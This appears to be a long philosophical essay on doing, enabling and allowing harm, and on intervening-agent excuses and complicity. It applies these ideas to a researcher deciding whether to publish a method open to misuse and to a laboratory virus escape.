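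His positive argument uses cases of self-defence and cases of people who act on a reasonable belief that an obstacle to harm will stay in place. Both ideas apply to the hill case. Suppose Bill sees Sue reaching for the rock and can stop her only by throwing a stone that will break her arm. It seems he may throw it. If Sue were merely standing by, it would be much harder to accept that Bill may break her arm to make her help. Or suppose Bill sat down where he did only because he could see the rock above him. If Sue removes the rock, she exposes him to a danger he had taken reasonable care to avoid, which she would not do by failing to put a rock there.

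The respirator and the net also test only one kind of justification, the greater good of other people. Barry and colleagues suggest that enabling harm is easier to justify than doing harm when the reason is the greater good, but harder to justify than allowing harm when the reason is a cost to oneself. Barry and Øverland's book gives an example of the second kind of reason. Someone can protect their own limb from a runaway cart only by moving a rock, which clears the way for another cart to kill an innocent person. Barry and Øverland think moving the rock is plainly impermissible. If so, this counts against the Equivalence Hypothesis, because few people think anyone must sacrifice a limb to rescue a stranger. Woollard does not find it plain that moving the rock is impermissible. In a variation on her case of the parked car, a snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he drives to hospital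 at once. She thinks he may take the car if it is his own but not if it is Victor's.

The Equivalence Hypothesis looks weakest when extended from removing obstacles to supplying means, an extension that Rickless's definition does not make. Suppose a government could protect protesters in a neighbouring dictatorship by sending troops, but many of the troops would die. The government may well be permitted to keep them at home. Now suppose the dictator threatens to kill the same number of the government's soldiers unless it sells him rifles to use on the protesters. If supplying the rifles were no harder to justify than failing to protect the protesters, the threat would be enough to justify the sale. That is hard to believe, or at least much less obvious than that the government may keep its troops at home.

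### The argument that enabling is like doing

Kadri Vihvelin and Terrance Tomkow emphasise whether a harm comes about through an action. Barry and colleagues list them with Quinn among the philosophers who would say that Sue does harm in Remove. The argument is that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, and that a person does harm when it happens because of something they did. Bill's injury happens because Sue took away the rock, so she needs as good a reason for doing that as she would need for pushing the cart.

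Jonathan Schaffer observes that in many guns, pulling the trigger fires the bullet essentially by removing a barrier. Shooting someone is a very clear case of doing harm, so an act cannot be less serious merely because it consists of removing a barrier. Rickless can accept this, since he can say of the gun, as he does of the gallows, that nothing threatened the victim until someone released the mechanism. But the example does refute the view that removing a barrier is always a lesser wrong.

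An example that goes back to Bennett is a problem for the view that acting in a way that leads to harm is enough to count as doing harm. A man whose accountant has authority over his money learns that, because of a misunderstanding, the accountant is about to sign away a tenth of the man's income to save people in a remote village. He phones to stop the payment. The phone call is an action, and the villagers die because of it, but it seems no worse than never having arranged a donation.

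McMahan can explain this because he holds only that removing protection is sometimes like doing harm, depending mainly on whether the person who removes the protection also provided it. The money was the man's own and had not yet reached the village. In a pair of cases that Woollard discusses in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, McMahan says that an enemy who sneaks into a hospital and switches off a patient's respirator does harm, while a doctor who switches it off with official approval merely allows harm.

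The passer-by is a better test of the two views than the enemy because he means well. Rickless thinks the passer-by merely allows harm to the jumper. By McMahan's criterion, he does harm because the net was not his, unless he counts as acting for the firefighter. McMahan does allow for people who act on another's behalf or as a team. It isn't clear that intuition can settle the disagreement. Someone who is sure that the passer-by may move the net could explain that by comparing him to the bystander in the trolley problem, rather than by saying that he merely allows harm. McMahan concluded that these intuitions may seem "not so well grounded as one could wish" as their sources become clearer.

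McMahan's criterion does not apply to supplying means, because there is no protection to remove. The simpler argument from action does apply. By that argument, the government's sale of the rifles is as hard to justify as firing on the protesters, because they died as a result of the sale. This may be the right judgment if the dictator sent a list of targets with the order. But a baker who sold the soldiers breakfast also acted, and perhaps they could not have marched without it, so the argument from action alone gives no reason to treat the baker more leniently than the arms seller.

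### The argument that enabling is in between

Barry and Øverland's argument depends on the idea of "giving rise to cost". People give rise to cost when their location, movements or agency have the consequence that someone else suffers a harm. If they were not there, the other person would be all right. As Woollard sets it out, the argument runs as follows:

1. People who give rise to cost may have to bear more to protect others from harm than people who do not.
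2. Outside special cases in which the harm would have happened anyway, people who do or enable harm give rise to cost, and people who merely allow it do not.
3. How much more they must bear depends on how far they can control whether they give rise to cost.
4. People who do harm have more control over this than people who enable it.
5. So people must bear the most to avoid doing harm, less to avoid enabling it, and least to avoid allowing it.

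In *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, Barry explains the moral appeal of the idea by imagining what a victim could say to someone who has done or enabled harm: "I would be doing just fine if you were not around". Bill can say this to Sue in Remove but not in Stay Back, because there the cart would have hit him even if she had never gone near the hill.

However, the same complaint applies to some people who merely allow harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from Shelly Kagan in which a king's younger brother squanders his inheritance and begs for food. The king refuses, and the brother starves. If the king had never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and had plenty to eat. Barry and Øverland could reply that we should imagine the king being away from the palace that day, not never having existed. The brother would then have starved anyway.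 This seems the natural comparison, but they would need a principle for choosing it.

The premise about control has a different problem. Sue has less control in Remove than in Push because her act hurts Bill only if a cart is already coming. But if she can see the cart, it is unclear why that should make her act easier to justify. An example in Barry's own reply to critics suggests it should not. A hundred people are tipping waste into a river, and the waste will kill a woman downstream only if all of them do it. Barry thinks that one of them, Susan, must not add her waste, even to save two other people, if she knows that hers is necessary for the woman's death. Whether Susan's act contributes to a death depends on the other ninety-nine, but in his view this does not weaken her responsibility when she knows they will add their waste. The same should be true of Sue if she can see the cart.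 The control argument is much stronger for people who don't know what else is happening, which may be true of many enablers.

Barry and Øverland classify the arms sale as enabling, and it gives rise to harm if the dictator could not have got rifles elsewhere. Their view is that knowingly supplying means is particularly problematic, although the seller has limited control because the dictator must still decide to use the rifles. That limited control might make the sale seem less serious than knowingly removing the rock. Barry repeats the book's view in a reply to two critics who took it to treat enabling as a failure to prevent harm.

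The control argument cannot explain this, since it supports the opposite conclusion. Perhaps the reason is that an arms seller helps someone carry out a wrongful plan, whereas Sue only gets out of the way of a cart. If so, the seriousness of supplying the means for harm depends partly on the supplier's relation to the wrongdoer, and we cannot measure it by comparing cases about carts and rocks. Barry's remark also applies only to people who know what they are doing, and "particularly problematic" does not mean that the seller is as bad as the soldiers.

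### Who should compensate the victim

When Barry and colleagues asked people to classify the cart stories, the evidence for a separate category of enabling was stronger for Interpose, where John's rock blocks the victim's escape, than for Remove. The difference between Remove and Push in the share of "enabling" answers narrowly missed statistical significance. A third experiment used the same eight vignettes with 240 new participants to test how people judge enablers.

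Participants rated how far they agreed that John should compensate the victim, Tom, for the injury, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (fully). The average ratings were:

| Story | John knew | John could not have known | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Push | 6.17 | 4.87 | 1.30 |
| Interpose | 6.00 | 2.60 | 3.40 |
| Remove | 5.87 | 2.50 | 3.37 |
| Stay Back | 4.27 | 2.63 | 1.64 |

When John knew, participants judged him about as severely for enabling the harm, by blocking Tom's escape or removing the rock, as for pushing the cart, and less severely if he only stood by. When he could not have known, they still tended to think he should pay if he had pushed the cart, but they treated both kinds of enabling like standing by. Barry and colleagues conclude that people regard a culpable enabler as more like someone who does harm and an innocent enabler as more like someone who allows it.

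One possible explanation is that people hold someone who pushes a cart answerable for where it goes, even if he is blameless, much as they might expect a person who accidentally breaks a vase to pay for it. They do not seem to hold John answerable in this way if he moves a rock without knowing that it is protecting anyone. But if he knows it is protecting Tom, he chooses that Tom will get hurt when he moves it, and the mechanical difference between moving the rock and pushing the cart may no longer seem important.

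These ratings only partly match the ranking that Barry and Øverland defend. Enabling falls in the middle when the two versions are averaged, at 4.18 for Remove and 4.30 for Interpose, compared with 5.52 for Push and about 3.45 for Stay Back, but in neither version alone was it rated clearly between the other two. It differed from them in how much the rating depended on whether John knew.

The experiment is also too small to show that people see no difference between knowingly pushing the cart and knowingly removing the rock. With 30 readers per vignette and ratings already near the top of the scale, it could well have missed a difference of half a point. Because the "knew" versions also specified that John could easily have avoided the harm, the experiment cannot separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of having an easy alternative.

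### What surveys can show about morality

Surveys like this are useful because they can test claims about what people ordinarily think. Philosophers often say that their distinctions belong to common-sense morality, but they may be relying on the reactions of a few colleagues. If nearly everyone had rated people who knowingly enable harm about the same as bystanders, it would have been hard to argue that common sense puts enabling harm close to doing it.

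According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers in this debate allow that common intuitions about particular cases could be wrong. It also describes an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that gives some reason for caution about relying on such intuitions. Participants chose between two treatment plans for a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the plans were described in terms of lives saved, 72 per cent preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When they were described in terms of deaths, only 22 per cent preferred the same certain outcome, now worded as 400 people dying.

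Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people mind a loss more than they mind missing a gain. Frances Kamm replies that this cannot fully explain the difference between doing and allowing harm. It seems wrong to run over one healthy person to get five others to hospital in time for an antidote, even though all six stand to lose their lives. This is a good reply for doing and allowing, but judgments about enabling may depend more on whether something is framed as a loss or a missed gain. Sue's act could be described as taking Bill's protection from him or as no longer letting a rock protect him, and the wording might well affect how people judge her.

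Later work also bears on how far to trust such judgments. In 2020, Rodríguez-Arias and colleagues concluded from experiments that moral considerations determine whether people see conduct at the end of life as doing or allowing. Colombo suggested in 2024 that this distinction is a useful rule of thumb for identifying who is especially responsible for a harm, but less reliable in unusual or underdescribed cases. The stories about John are unusual and give little detail, so the distinction may be less reliable there.

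A more basic limitation for research is that nobody in the eight vignettes gives another person the means to hurt Tom. The experiments provide some evidence about a laboratory worker who removes a safeguard from an existing threat, but very little about an author whose reader uses the published work to poison someone.

### Publishing a method that may be misused

Suppose Vera has developed a method that will speed up work on vaccines. She knows that a reader might use it to poison people. Keeping the method secret would delay the vaccines, and she would probably lose a job.

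If enabling harm is like allowing it, even when one enables it by supplying the means, Vera may publish as long as the vaccines can be expected to save more people than the method endangers. She might even appeal to the loss of her job, since people needn't ruin their own lives to prevent every harm to strangers. But someone who takes this view needs an argument that supplying the means is like allowing the harm, and the case of the dictator's rifles suggests that a good one will be hard to find.

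If enabling harm is like doing it, Vera needs the kind of reason that would justify exposing people to the poison herself. If she were sure the poisoning would happen, saving more people would normally not be enough. But she could still be justified in publishing something dangerous if the risk were small, just as ambulance drivers are right to drive despite a small risk of running someone over, which would be doing harm. How strict this position is in practice depends heavily on how likely misuse is.

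On Barry and Øverland's view, the lives the vaccines would save may count for more than if Vera were going to poison someone herself, but her job counts for less than if she were merely failing to prevent a poisoning. She may have to accept a delay, or give up credit for the discovery, if that would make misuse less likely. Barry's remark about knowingly supplying means suggests she should accept greater sacrifices when she has reason to worry about a particular reader. An ordinary journal article differs from the arms sale because most of its readers are not planning to hurt anyone and Vera does not know whether any of them is.

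That uncertainty also makes the survey hard to apply to Vera. In one version of its story, John knew that Tom would get hurt, and in the other he had no way of knowing. When John was an enabler, the ratings for the two versions differed by more than three points on a seven-point scale. Vera knows that someone may get hurt, which puts her somewhere between the two versions.

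## Harm that comes through another person's choice

Suppose Vera publishes her method and a reader uses it to poison people. She can point out that nobody forced or tricked him, that he knew what the poison would do, and that he could have chosen not to use it. If his free choice breaks the chain of responsibility between her paper and the deaths, he alone is responsible for them. This excuse goes further than the claim that enabling harm is less serious than doing it. If it works, Vera doesn't need to justify the deaths at all.

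### The case for excusing the researcher

The excuse has a well-known legal form. In a 1959 book on causation in the law, H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré described a principle that the "free, deliberate and informed intervention" of a second person normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility. *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, an article by Saba Bazargan-Forward, quotes their conditions. The second person must not be acting in concert with the first, and must either intend the harm or recklessly risk it. Lawyers call such an act a *novus actus interveniens*, or new intervening act.

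*Novus Actus and Beyond* (Du Bois-Pedain, 2021) discusses how the House of Lords applied the principle to a man who supplied a drug to an addict. The addict injected himself and died. The judges held that the supplier had not caused him to inject himself, because informed adults of sound mind make their own decisions.

The moral argument starts from the same respect for people's decisions. Attributing the poisoner's act to Vera seems to treat him as her tool, though he had his own reasons and could have acted otherwise. Vera also can't control the thousands of strangers who may read her paper, and Ehni (2008), in *Dual use and the ethical responsibility of scientists*, holds that people are responsible only for what they can control. If she were responsible for what all those readers do, the designer of the first baseball bat would seem to be responsible for every assault with a bat. Hart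 and Honoré offer a principle about when another person's choice interrupts a sequence, which Woollard's account of doing harm needed.

They also explain why the later choice should matter. According to *Causation in the Law*, an encyclopedia entry by John Gardner that shares its title with their book, they think that people who ask what caused something want to know what was abnormal, and trace the story back until they reach a new and independent abnormality. Gardner imagines a man who has been stabbed and will survive if he gets to hospital, but a bridge collapses under the ambulance and he drowns. Anyone who asks why he drowned wants to hear about the bridge. Similarly, anyone who asks why Vera's reader killed people will want to hear about the reader, and probably not about the journal.

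### Doubts about the broken chain

This explanation shows which cause people find more informative, but the excuse needs more than that. Gardner points out that the stabbing contributed to the drowning by putting the man in the ambulance. It isn't easy to see why adding the bridge to the explanation should remove the stabbing from it. The legal theorist Sanford Kadish thought that criminal lawyers cannot treat voluntary actions as caused, but admitted that the source of the underlying view was "a bit mysterious". Bazargan-Forward, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, calls the view "an intuition in search of a foundation".

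Judges do not apply the principle consistently either. Du Bois-Pedain mentions a police officer who fired at a suspect and killed the person the suspect was using as a human shield. The officer acted voluntarily, and carelessly enough for a civil court to find negligence, but the criminal court still held that the suspect had caused the death.

Du Bois-Pedain prefers an approach from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. In his view, the more expectable someone's behaviour is, the less likely it is to break the connection with what came before, even if the behaviour is voluntary. Feinberg also asks how strong a push the first person gave. This partly favours Vera, because her paper gives an ordinary reader no push towards poisoning anyone, so if a reader does it, most of the explanation lies in him. But how expectable the poisoning is depends on whom one has in mind. It might be astonishing for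 any particular subscriber to turn out to be a poisoner, but not for one person in a hundred thousand to do so.

A weaker argument for treating Vera more leniently is that harm is less likely when it depends on someone else's decision. Suppose publication creates a 10 per cent chance that somebody will attempt a poisoning, and half of such attempts succeed. Vera then creates a 5 per cent chance of deaths, and the poisoner creates a 50 per cent chance. This difference is real, but it does not depend on the poisoner's freedom, because an unreliable machine in his place would lower the odds just as much. Bazargan-Forward also describes a case where the odds go the other way. The first person's act creates a more than 90 per cent chance of harm, nearly all of it through one dangerous associate. Someone other than that associate then causes the harm, by an act that had only a 5 per cent chance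 of causing it.

The excuse also creates a problem for the benefit defense. Vera's method saves nobody until other people decide to develop vaccines with it, test them and give them to patients. If other people's free choices relieve her of responsibility for the deaths, they would seem to deny her credit for the lives saved too. She could reply that only wrongful choices have this effect, but she would need to explain why, since a doctor's decision is as free and informed as a poisoner's. In his chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's collection, Thomas Douglas suggests that someone could still treat some benefits differently from harms, because a scientist is at most an accomplice to a later act of biological warfare but is the principal producer of new knowledge, which may be valuable in itself. This argument doesn't cover the lives that vaccines save, though, and few researchers would want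 to defend dangerous work by the intrinsic value of knowledge alone.

*How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action* (Blomberg 2023) attacks the excuse most directly. In both of its main stories, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. In the first, Stringer shoots at Mouzone with an 80 per cent chance of killing him, and succeeds. In the second, Stringer knows that Mouzone murdered the beloved of Omar, a violent robber who believes the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth, expecting the same 80 per cent chance that this will lead to Mouzone's death. Omar could resist the desire for revenge, but he freely decides to kill Mouzone and does so.

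Blomberg argues that Stringer is equally to blame for the killing in both stories:

1. Strictly speaking, all that people directly control is what they decide and how they move. Stringer moves a finger in one story and his lips and tongue in the other.
2. People are nevertheless to blame for a death if they intended and foresaw that their movements would bring it about, and it came about in roughly the way they foresaw.
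3. This is true of Stringer in both stories.

Blomberg uses another case to answer the objection that Omar, unlike a bullet, has a choice. Stringer poisons Mouzone's food, and Omar, who has the antidote, chooses not to give it to him. Omar could have stopped the poison from killing Mouzone, but nobody would excuse Stringer because of that.

Blomberg acknowledges that no legal system he knows of would punish Stringer for telling the truth. That may be good policy, because courts cannot easily find out what somebody like Stringer foresaw. If so, the legal rule reflects the limits of evidence and lends little support to a moral excuse. Blomberg cites Michael Zimmerman's 1985 article on intervening agents to support the idea that foresight matters here, rather than the number of steps or people in between.

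Unlike Vera, Stringer wants the death and knows whom he is talking to. But Blomberg thinks it plausible that someone who recklessly or negligently brings about another person's wrong is responsible for it, though less than fully to blame. The stories refute the general claim that a person is never responsible for harm that comes through someone else's free choice, but they don't establish that Vera has done anything wrong.

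### Uniacke's two conditions

Suzanne Uniacke, in another chapter of Rappert and Selgelid, sets out when a person is responsible for what someone else goes on to do. It is enough that, at the time of acting,

1. the person can reasonably foresee that another agent will bring about the bad effect, and
2. by acting, the person provides that agent with the means or the opportunity to bring it about.

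Uniacke says "if", not "only if", so she allows that people can be responsible in other ways. She uses "responsible" to mean that the person must take the bad effect into account when deciding what to do, and that others may ask them to account for it afterwards. Someone who meets both conditions is still blameless if they have a justification or excuse.

She reaches these conditions through three cases, which she uses to ask whether the doctrine of double effect can cover harm that other people do. In the first, a driver's brakes fail on a hill. The driver can avoid oncoming traffic and some children on a crossing by swerving left, but she foresees that somebody will jostle a pedestrian into her path. She will hit him only because of the jostler, but she obviously still has to consider him when deciding whether to swerve. Another person's wrongful contribution to a harm does not by itself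 remove one's own responsibility for it. The case differs from publishing, however, because the driver's own car hits the pedestrian.

In the second case, the Gestapo threatens to torture or kill a hostage unless someone reveals where a Jewish family is hiding. A person who refuses can foresee what will happen to the hostage. But the refusal doesn't give the Gestapo any means of hurting him, and Uniacke says that his injuries would be wholly due to the Gestapo's actions. The condition about means distinguishes this person from a researcher who publishes, who may foresee another's crime equally well but has also given the criminal something to use. Some people would say that the person who refuses is responsible too, and Uniacke does not try to settle that.

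Uniacke's third case is a bartender who takes the job knowing that, however careful he is, he will almost certainly serve someone who then drives drunk and perhaps kills somebody. She thinks this is probably the closest of the three to dual-use research. The bartender's act helps another person do wrong, and the harm comes later and indirectly. The case also suggests that responsibility in her sense can be modest. Hardly anyone thinks it wrong to work in a bar, but a bartender has to keep an eye on how much his customers drink, and he would be badly at fault if he poured another whisky for a man holding his car keys.

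Uniacke also thinks that someone who enables a harm has a stronger duty to prevent it than a bystander has. If the drunk customer walks towards his car, another drinker who notices ought to say something, as anybody should. The bartender ought to do more to stop him, even if it is more trouble, because he helped to create the danger. Uniacke reasons that the duty not to do harm extends to a duty not to provide others with the means of doing it. This duty concerns the bartender's own conduct, whereas the other drinker has only the general duty to prevent harm.

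Uniacke argues for this only briefly, but an example from Bazargan-Forward helps to explain it. A construction worker carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight. On a security camera he sees a vandal approach. If the vandal takes the bulldozer and wrecks someone's property, the worker will have contributed to the damage, and if the vandal escapes, the owner may demand compensation from the worker. A stranger watching the same screen has a reason to prevent the damage, but the worker has an additional reason, because what happens next will determine what he has to answer for. This explanation works best for people who were already at fault. The duty Uniacke describes is broader, since the bartender has it even if he has made no mistake.

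For Vera, it would mean that if she hears somebody is trying to misuse her method, she should be more willing than other chemists to spend time and money preventing it.

### Principles against supplying the means

Miller argues that one should not foreseeably provide others with the means to do great harm intentionally, whether or not one intends to provide those means. He calls this the "no means to harm" principle and derives it from the more basic principle that one should do no harm. He assumes that what one provides really is a means to great harm, and that the people who get it will do great harm given the chance.

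The assumption about the recipients is easier to apply to an arms sale than to a journal article, since most of the article's readers are harmless. The principle permits almost any publication if it applies only when the recipients in general would do great harm, but it counts against publishing much ordinary chemistry if one dangerous reader is enough. Miller says that applying the principle is very often a matter of judgment, largely because future harms are uncertain, and decisions about publications depend mostly on that judgment.

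Miller does not regard the principle as absolute. His example of a permissible exception is giving guns to the police so that they can defend themselves and others. It is doubtful that this is an exception, because police officers are presumably not people who will do great harm given the chance. One of Miller's assumptions therefore fails, and the principle doesn't apply to them. A real exception would be research that will help a few malevolent people but is valuable enough to go ahead anyway. Miller allows that researchers who infringe the principle may sometimes be justified, but the police example doesn't help them work out when.

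John Forge, a philosopher who writes about weapons research, argues in *Purposes and Means* that if it is wrong to harm, it is wrong to provide the means to harm. He applies this principle to people who design weapons because, on his account, being a means to harm is what makes something a weapon. He allows justified exceptions, but he thinks that no weapon is inherently defensive, so the justification has to come from the circumstances in which people will use the weapon.

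A weapon's design outlasts the circumstances in which it was made. In Philosophy Now's *No Consolation For Kalashnikov*, Forge observes that weapons research first produces plans and know-how, and only then guns. The design of the AK-47 won't wear out as individual rifles do, and unless the plans are lost, people can go on using them in situations the designer never imagined. A designer who works for a country with a just cause may therefore help to arm a country without one fifty years later.

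Vera has not designed a weapon, because poisoning people is only one possible use of her method and not the one she developed it for. Forge's argument from what a weapon is therefore does not apply to her, but what he says about designs does. The bartender can refuse to serve a customer who is already drunk, but an author can't take a method back from readers who turn out to be dangerous. Authors therefore have a reason to do more of their thinking beforehand than bartenders need to.

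### The inventor and the nerve gas

Publishing is also a form of speech, and some defences of free speech rely on a version of the intervening-agent argument. T. M. Scanlon's *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972), which Miller cites in connection with his own principle, argues that a government may not justify banning speech on the ground that it convinces people that some harmful act is worth doing. In Scanlon's view, a listener who acts on what he hears has weighed the reasons for himself, and his judgment supersedes the speaker's contribution.

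But Scanlon did not think this protected everything that people say or print. He imagined a misanthropic inventor who discovers a simple way for anyone to make nerve gas at home. Scanlon thought the law could clearly stop the inventor from handing out the recipe on leaflets, just as it could stop him from handing out the gas. The recipe helps people who already think killing is a good idea, but it doesn't persuade anyone that it is. Telling a bank robber the combination of the safe is the same kind of help.

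Scanlon accepts the intervening-agent argument for persuasion and rejects it for technical help. Gardner suggests in his entry on causation that the law makes people bear more risk for what they give others a reason to do than for what they merely give them an opportunity to do. There is little real conflict between the two views, because they address different questions. Gardner is explaining why someone who stabs a man may have to answer for a botched attempt to rescue him. The stabbing gave the rescuer a reason to act. Scanlon is concerned with what a government may stop people from saying to each other, and he gives persuasion special protection because he thinks adults should make up their own minds.

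The example is a good answer to the claim that a paper can't hurt anybody because it is only information. It doesn't show that Vera should keep quiet, because she wants to speed up vaccines and her method would do that, while the inventor hates people and his recipe has no obvious good use. Scanlon is also asking about the law, and publishing a paper might be wrong even if giving officials the power to ban it would be worse.

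### Complicity

Complicity is responsibility for taking part in someone else's wrong. It is a separate ground of responsibility because it does not require showing that one caused the outcome oneself. An accomplice helps or encourages a crime that another person, the principal, carries out. Kadish thought complicity and causation were contrasting ways of being responsible in law. Someone can therefore believe that a murderer's free choice breaks the causal chain and still hold the person who sold him the gun guilty of something. Lawyers who accept the intervening-agent principle never meant it to excuse everyone else involved in the wrong.

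A person can even be an accomplice without making the crime any more likely. In one of Gardner's examples, a hired killer buys a gun from one person, while another reminds him how much he hates the victim. He could have got a gun elsewhere, and he hated the victim quite enough already. The death would have happened without either of them, but both are complicit in it. (Whether a researcher is off the hook because others would have made the same discovery is a related question.)

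It is less clear whether an accomplice has to share the wrongdoer's aim, but another of Bazargan-Forward's cases suggests not. A woman borrows a car from a friend who knows she wants it for an illegal race, and during the race she hits a pedestrian. The friend didn't want anyone to get hurt and needn't have cared about the race. Still, he knowingly helped her do something reckless, and it would be strange for him to tell the pedestrian that the accident had nothing to do with him. A gun dealer who knows that his customer plans a murder, but only wants the money, seems an even clearer case. The dealer would be worse if he wanted the murder to succeed, but he is complicit even if he doesn't.

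If knowledge is enough, complicity covers a researcher who sends a sample to a colleague while knowing what the colleague intends to do with it. Publishing is harder to classify because the author usually knows of no particular plan. Ehni distinguishes four degrees of complicity:

1. consciously contributing to the success of an immoral act;
2. causing or encouraging somebody else to do it;
3. encouraging third parties to be more tolerant of it;
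4. disagreeing with people who condemn it.

Ehni applies these degrees to a scientist who publishes a technique for making a kind of bacteria more harmful, some months before an attack based on the paper. The scientist did not consciously contribute to the attack, urge anyone to carry it out, or speak in its favour. Ehni thinks a weak version of the second degree may still apply, because the scientist created one of the conditions that the attack needed. He compares publishing the paper to leaving a pile of stones, or a description of how to make stones, lying around. There is usually nothing wrong with this, but it may be negligent if the scientist should have known that people nearby were looking for something to throw through windows.

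"Complicity" seems a slightly misleading word for this. Whoever leaves the stones there has been careless, which is a separate fault from joining in the window-breaking. It may be better to keep the word for people who know what they are helping with, and to call the others reckless or negligent. Ehni's assessment that the scientist bears a low degree of responsibility does not depend on the wording. He says that even a low degree could support strict duties when the outcome is fatal, and considers several, such as stopping the research or keeping the results secret. He concludes that they are imperfect duties in Kant's sense, so what they require depends on context and judgment. He also thinks scientific institutions should relieve individual scientists of them as far as possible.

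### The villain and the bridge

People sometimes enable a wrong while saving lives. In *Providing Aid and Foreseeing Harm*, Rowe imagines a hundred people who will die on an island unless rescuers build them a bridge. The rescuers foresee that a villain will use the bridge to reach a smaller island and kill twenty people who would otherwise live.

Rowe means this to resemble emergency aid in places where a brutal government or armed group will profit from it. Jennifer Rubenstein, a political theorist, holds that aid workers in such places have "spattered hands". They should carry on if the benefits outweigh the costs, but they bear some moral responsibility for what the wrongdoers do with the aid. Rowe disagrees, and his argument goes like this:

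1. Suppose there is no villain, but the rescuer carries a virus that is harmless to the hundred and will spread to the smaller island and kill the twenty. He may save the hundred, and he is not to blame for the deaths.
2. A rescuer who builds the bridge is no more to blame than the rescuer with the virus.
3. So a rescuer who builds the bridge is not to blame for what the villain does.

Part of the disagreement with Rubenstein is about what "responsible" means. Rowe takes being morally responsible for an action to mean deserving praise or blame for it. In Uniacke's sense, the rescuers are clearly responsible for what happens to the twenty. They foresee it, they provide the means, and if a relative of one of the dead asks why they built the bridge, they owe the relative an answer. They can answer that a hundred people would otherwise have died. If that answer is good enough, they are blameless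 in Rowe's sense but still responsible in Uniacke's.

Rowe's second reason for excusing the rescuers is that the villain has a separate plan, so the blame is all his. This is the intervening-agent excuse again, and changing the story casts doubt on it. If the hundred people were in no danger and the rescuers built the bridge to fetch some luggage, the villain's plan would be just as separate from theirs, but nobody would call them blameless. They would surely also be to blame if they could save the hundred and then pull up the bridge before the villain got to it, but didn't bother. The rescuers in the original story are blameless because they save many more people than the villain kills and have no safer way of doing it.

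The villain may still make some difference. Many people will find the rescuer who carries the virus harder to accept than the one who builds the bridge. Carrying a lethal virus to twenty people in order to save a hundred is similar to running over a healthy person while driving five dying people to hospital, which seems wrong. If building the bridge is easier to justify, perhaps that is because the rescuers enable the deaths but don't do the killing. An intervening choice would then lower the amount of good needed to justify going ahead, but a justification would still be needed.

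A good end can therefore leave the helper blameless, but the comparison with research has limits. Rowe stipulates that the bridge will save exactly a hundred people and lead to exactly twenty deaths, but Vera has no such figures. She is more like someone who builds a bridge because a hundred people might be stranded on the other side, and who thinks a villain might be nearby. She needs to have investigated both possibilities before she can give the rescuers' answer.

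### Whether the attacker's guilt reduces the researcher's

The poisoner is certainly worse than Vera, but his guilt doesn't necessarily reduce hers, though even people who reject the excuse may feel that it does. In Upworthy Science's *Who's Responsible If a Scientist's Work Is Used for Harm?*, the philosopher Heather Douglas says that if someone released a virus made with published research, that person would be the most to blame, because intentions matter. She adds that the scientists who did the research might be blameworthy too, especially if the misuse was easy to foresee.

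"He is more to blame" implies "she is less to blame than she would otherwise be" only if blame is a fixed amount that people divide among themselves. Blomberg calls this the "pie model" and lists Zimmerman among the many philosophers who have criticised it. Gardner suggests that lawyers may think of causal contributions in a similar way because courts award damages as a definite sum, and whatever one defendant pays, another doesn't have to. Contributions to the harm don't work like this. If a gangster hires someone to shoot his enemy, the gunman contributes exactly what he would have contributed if he had thought of the murder himself. Even with damages, common-law courts usually hold each substantial contributor liable for the whole amount.

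Bazargan-Forward explains how the final wrongdoer can be guiltier than someone whose carelessness helped him, without reducing that person's guilt. The worker who left the keys in the bulldozer has wronged only the owner of the property that the vandal destroys. The vandal wrongs the owner too, but he also wrongs the worker, by using the worker's mistake for a purpose the worker rejects and so making him liable for the damage. The vandal's extra guilt comes from this additional wrong. By the same reasoning, if Vera was careless in publishing, the poisoner has wronged her as well as his victims, and she still has to answer to the victims for her carelessness.

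Vera may be less blameworthy if misuse was very unlikely, if she took sensible precautions, or if the vaccines were urgently needed. Now suppose the police discover that the poisoner had a partner who was just as keen to kill. That doubles the malice involved, but it doesn't change what Vera knew or did, so it gives nobody a reason to blame her less.

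## Harm that comes through accidents and natural processes

Vera also keeps a virus in her freezer. Suppose it infects one of her technicians, he infects his family, and within a month people all over the town are dying. There is no poisoner this time. Hart and Honoré's principle requires a second person whose intervention is free, deliberate and informed, and a virus doesn't make choices. Vera may have other excuses, such as having taken every reasonable precaution, but she can't say that somebody else's choice breaks the causal link between her and the deaths.

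The technician takes the bus home, and a passenger who catches the virus from him visits her mother. Both trips are voluntary, but neither person knows about the infection. This can happen even with a well-known disease. Williams, Lewis and colleagues report in *Biosafety and Biosecurity* that in 2022, waste water monitoring in the Netherlands detected a wild poliovirus that came from a laboratory worker with no symptoms. The passenger has not chosen to infect her mother or to risk it, so on Hart and Honoré's test she has not intervened.

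Suppose the passenger finds out that she is infected and goes to a wedding anyway. She recklessly puts the guests at risk, and someone who accepts the excuse could hold her, rather than Vera, responsible for their illness. On Feinberg's approach this is doubtful, because if a thousand people are infected, a few can be expected to ignore the advice to stay at home. Even if the excuse worked, it would cover only the infections that began at the wedding.

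When a virus escapes by accident, the mistake that let it out is usually a human act too. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a study of 309 laboratory incidents from 2000 to 2021, of which 69.3 per cent involved procedural errors by staff. But a technician who picks up the wrong tube has not decided to release anything, and such mistakes are very predictable. Vera should therefore have planned for them if her experiment is safe only when nobody makes one.

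### Imposing a risk and doing harm

Letting a virus escape counts as doing harm on most accounts. But when a researcher starts an experiment with the virus in March, nobody is ill, and it is more natural to say that she imposes a risk on the town. If the virus escapes in June and kills people, starting the experiment will have contributed to their deaths. The same act can both impose a risk and do harm, as when a driver speeds past a school and hits a child.

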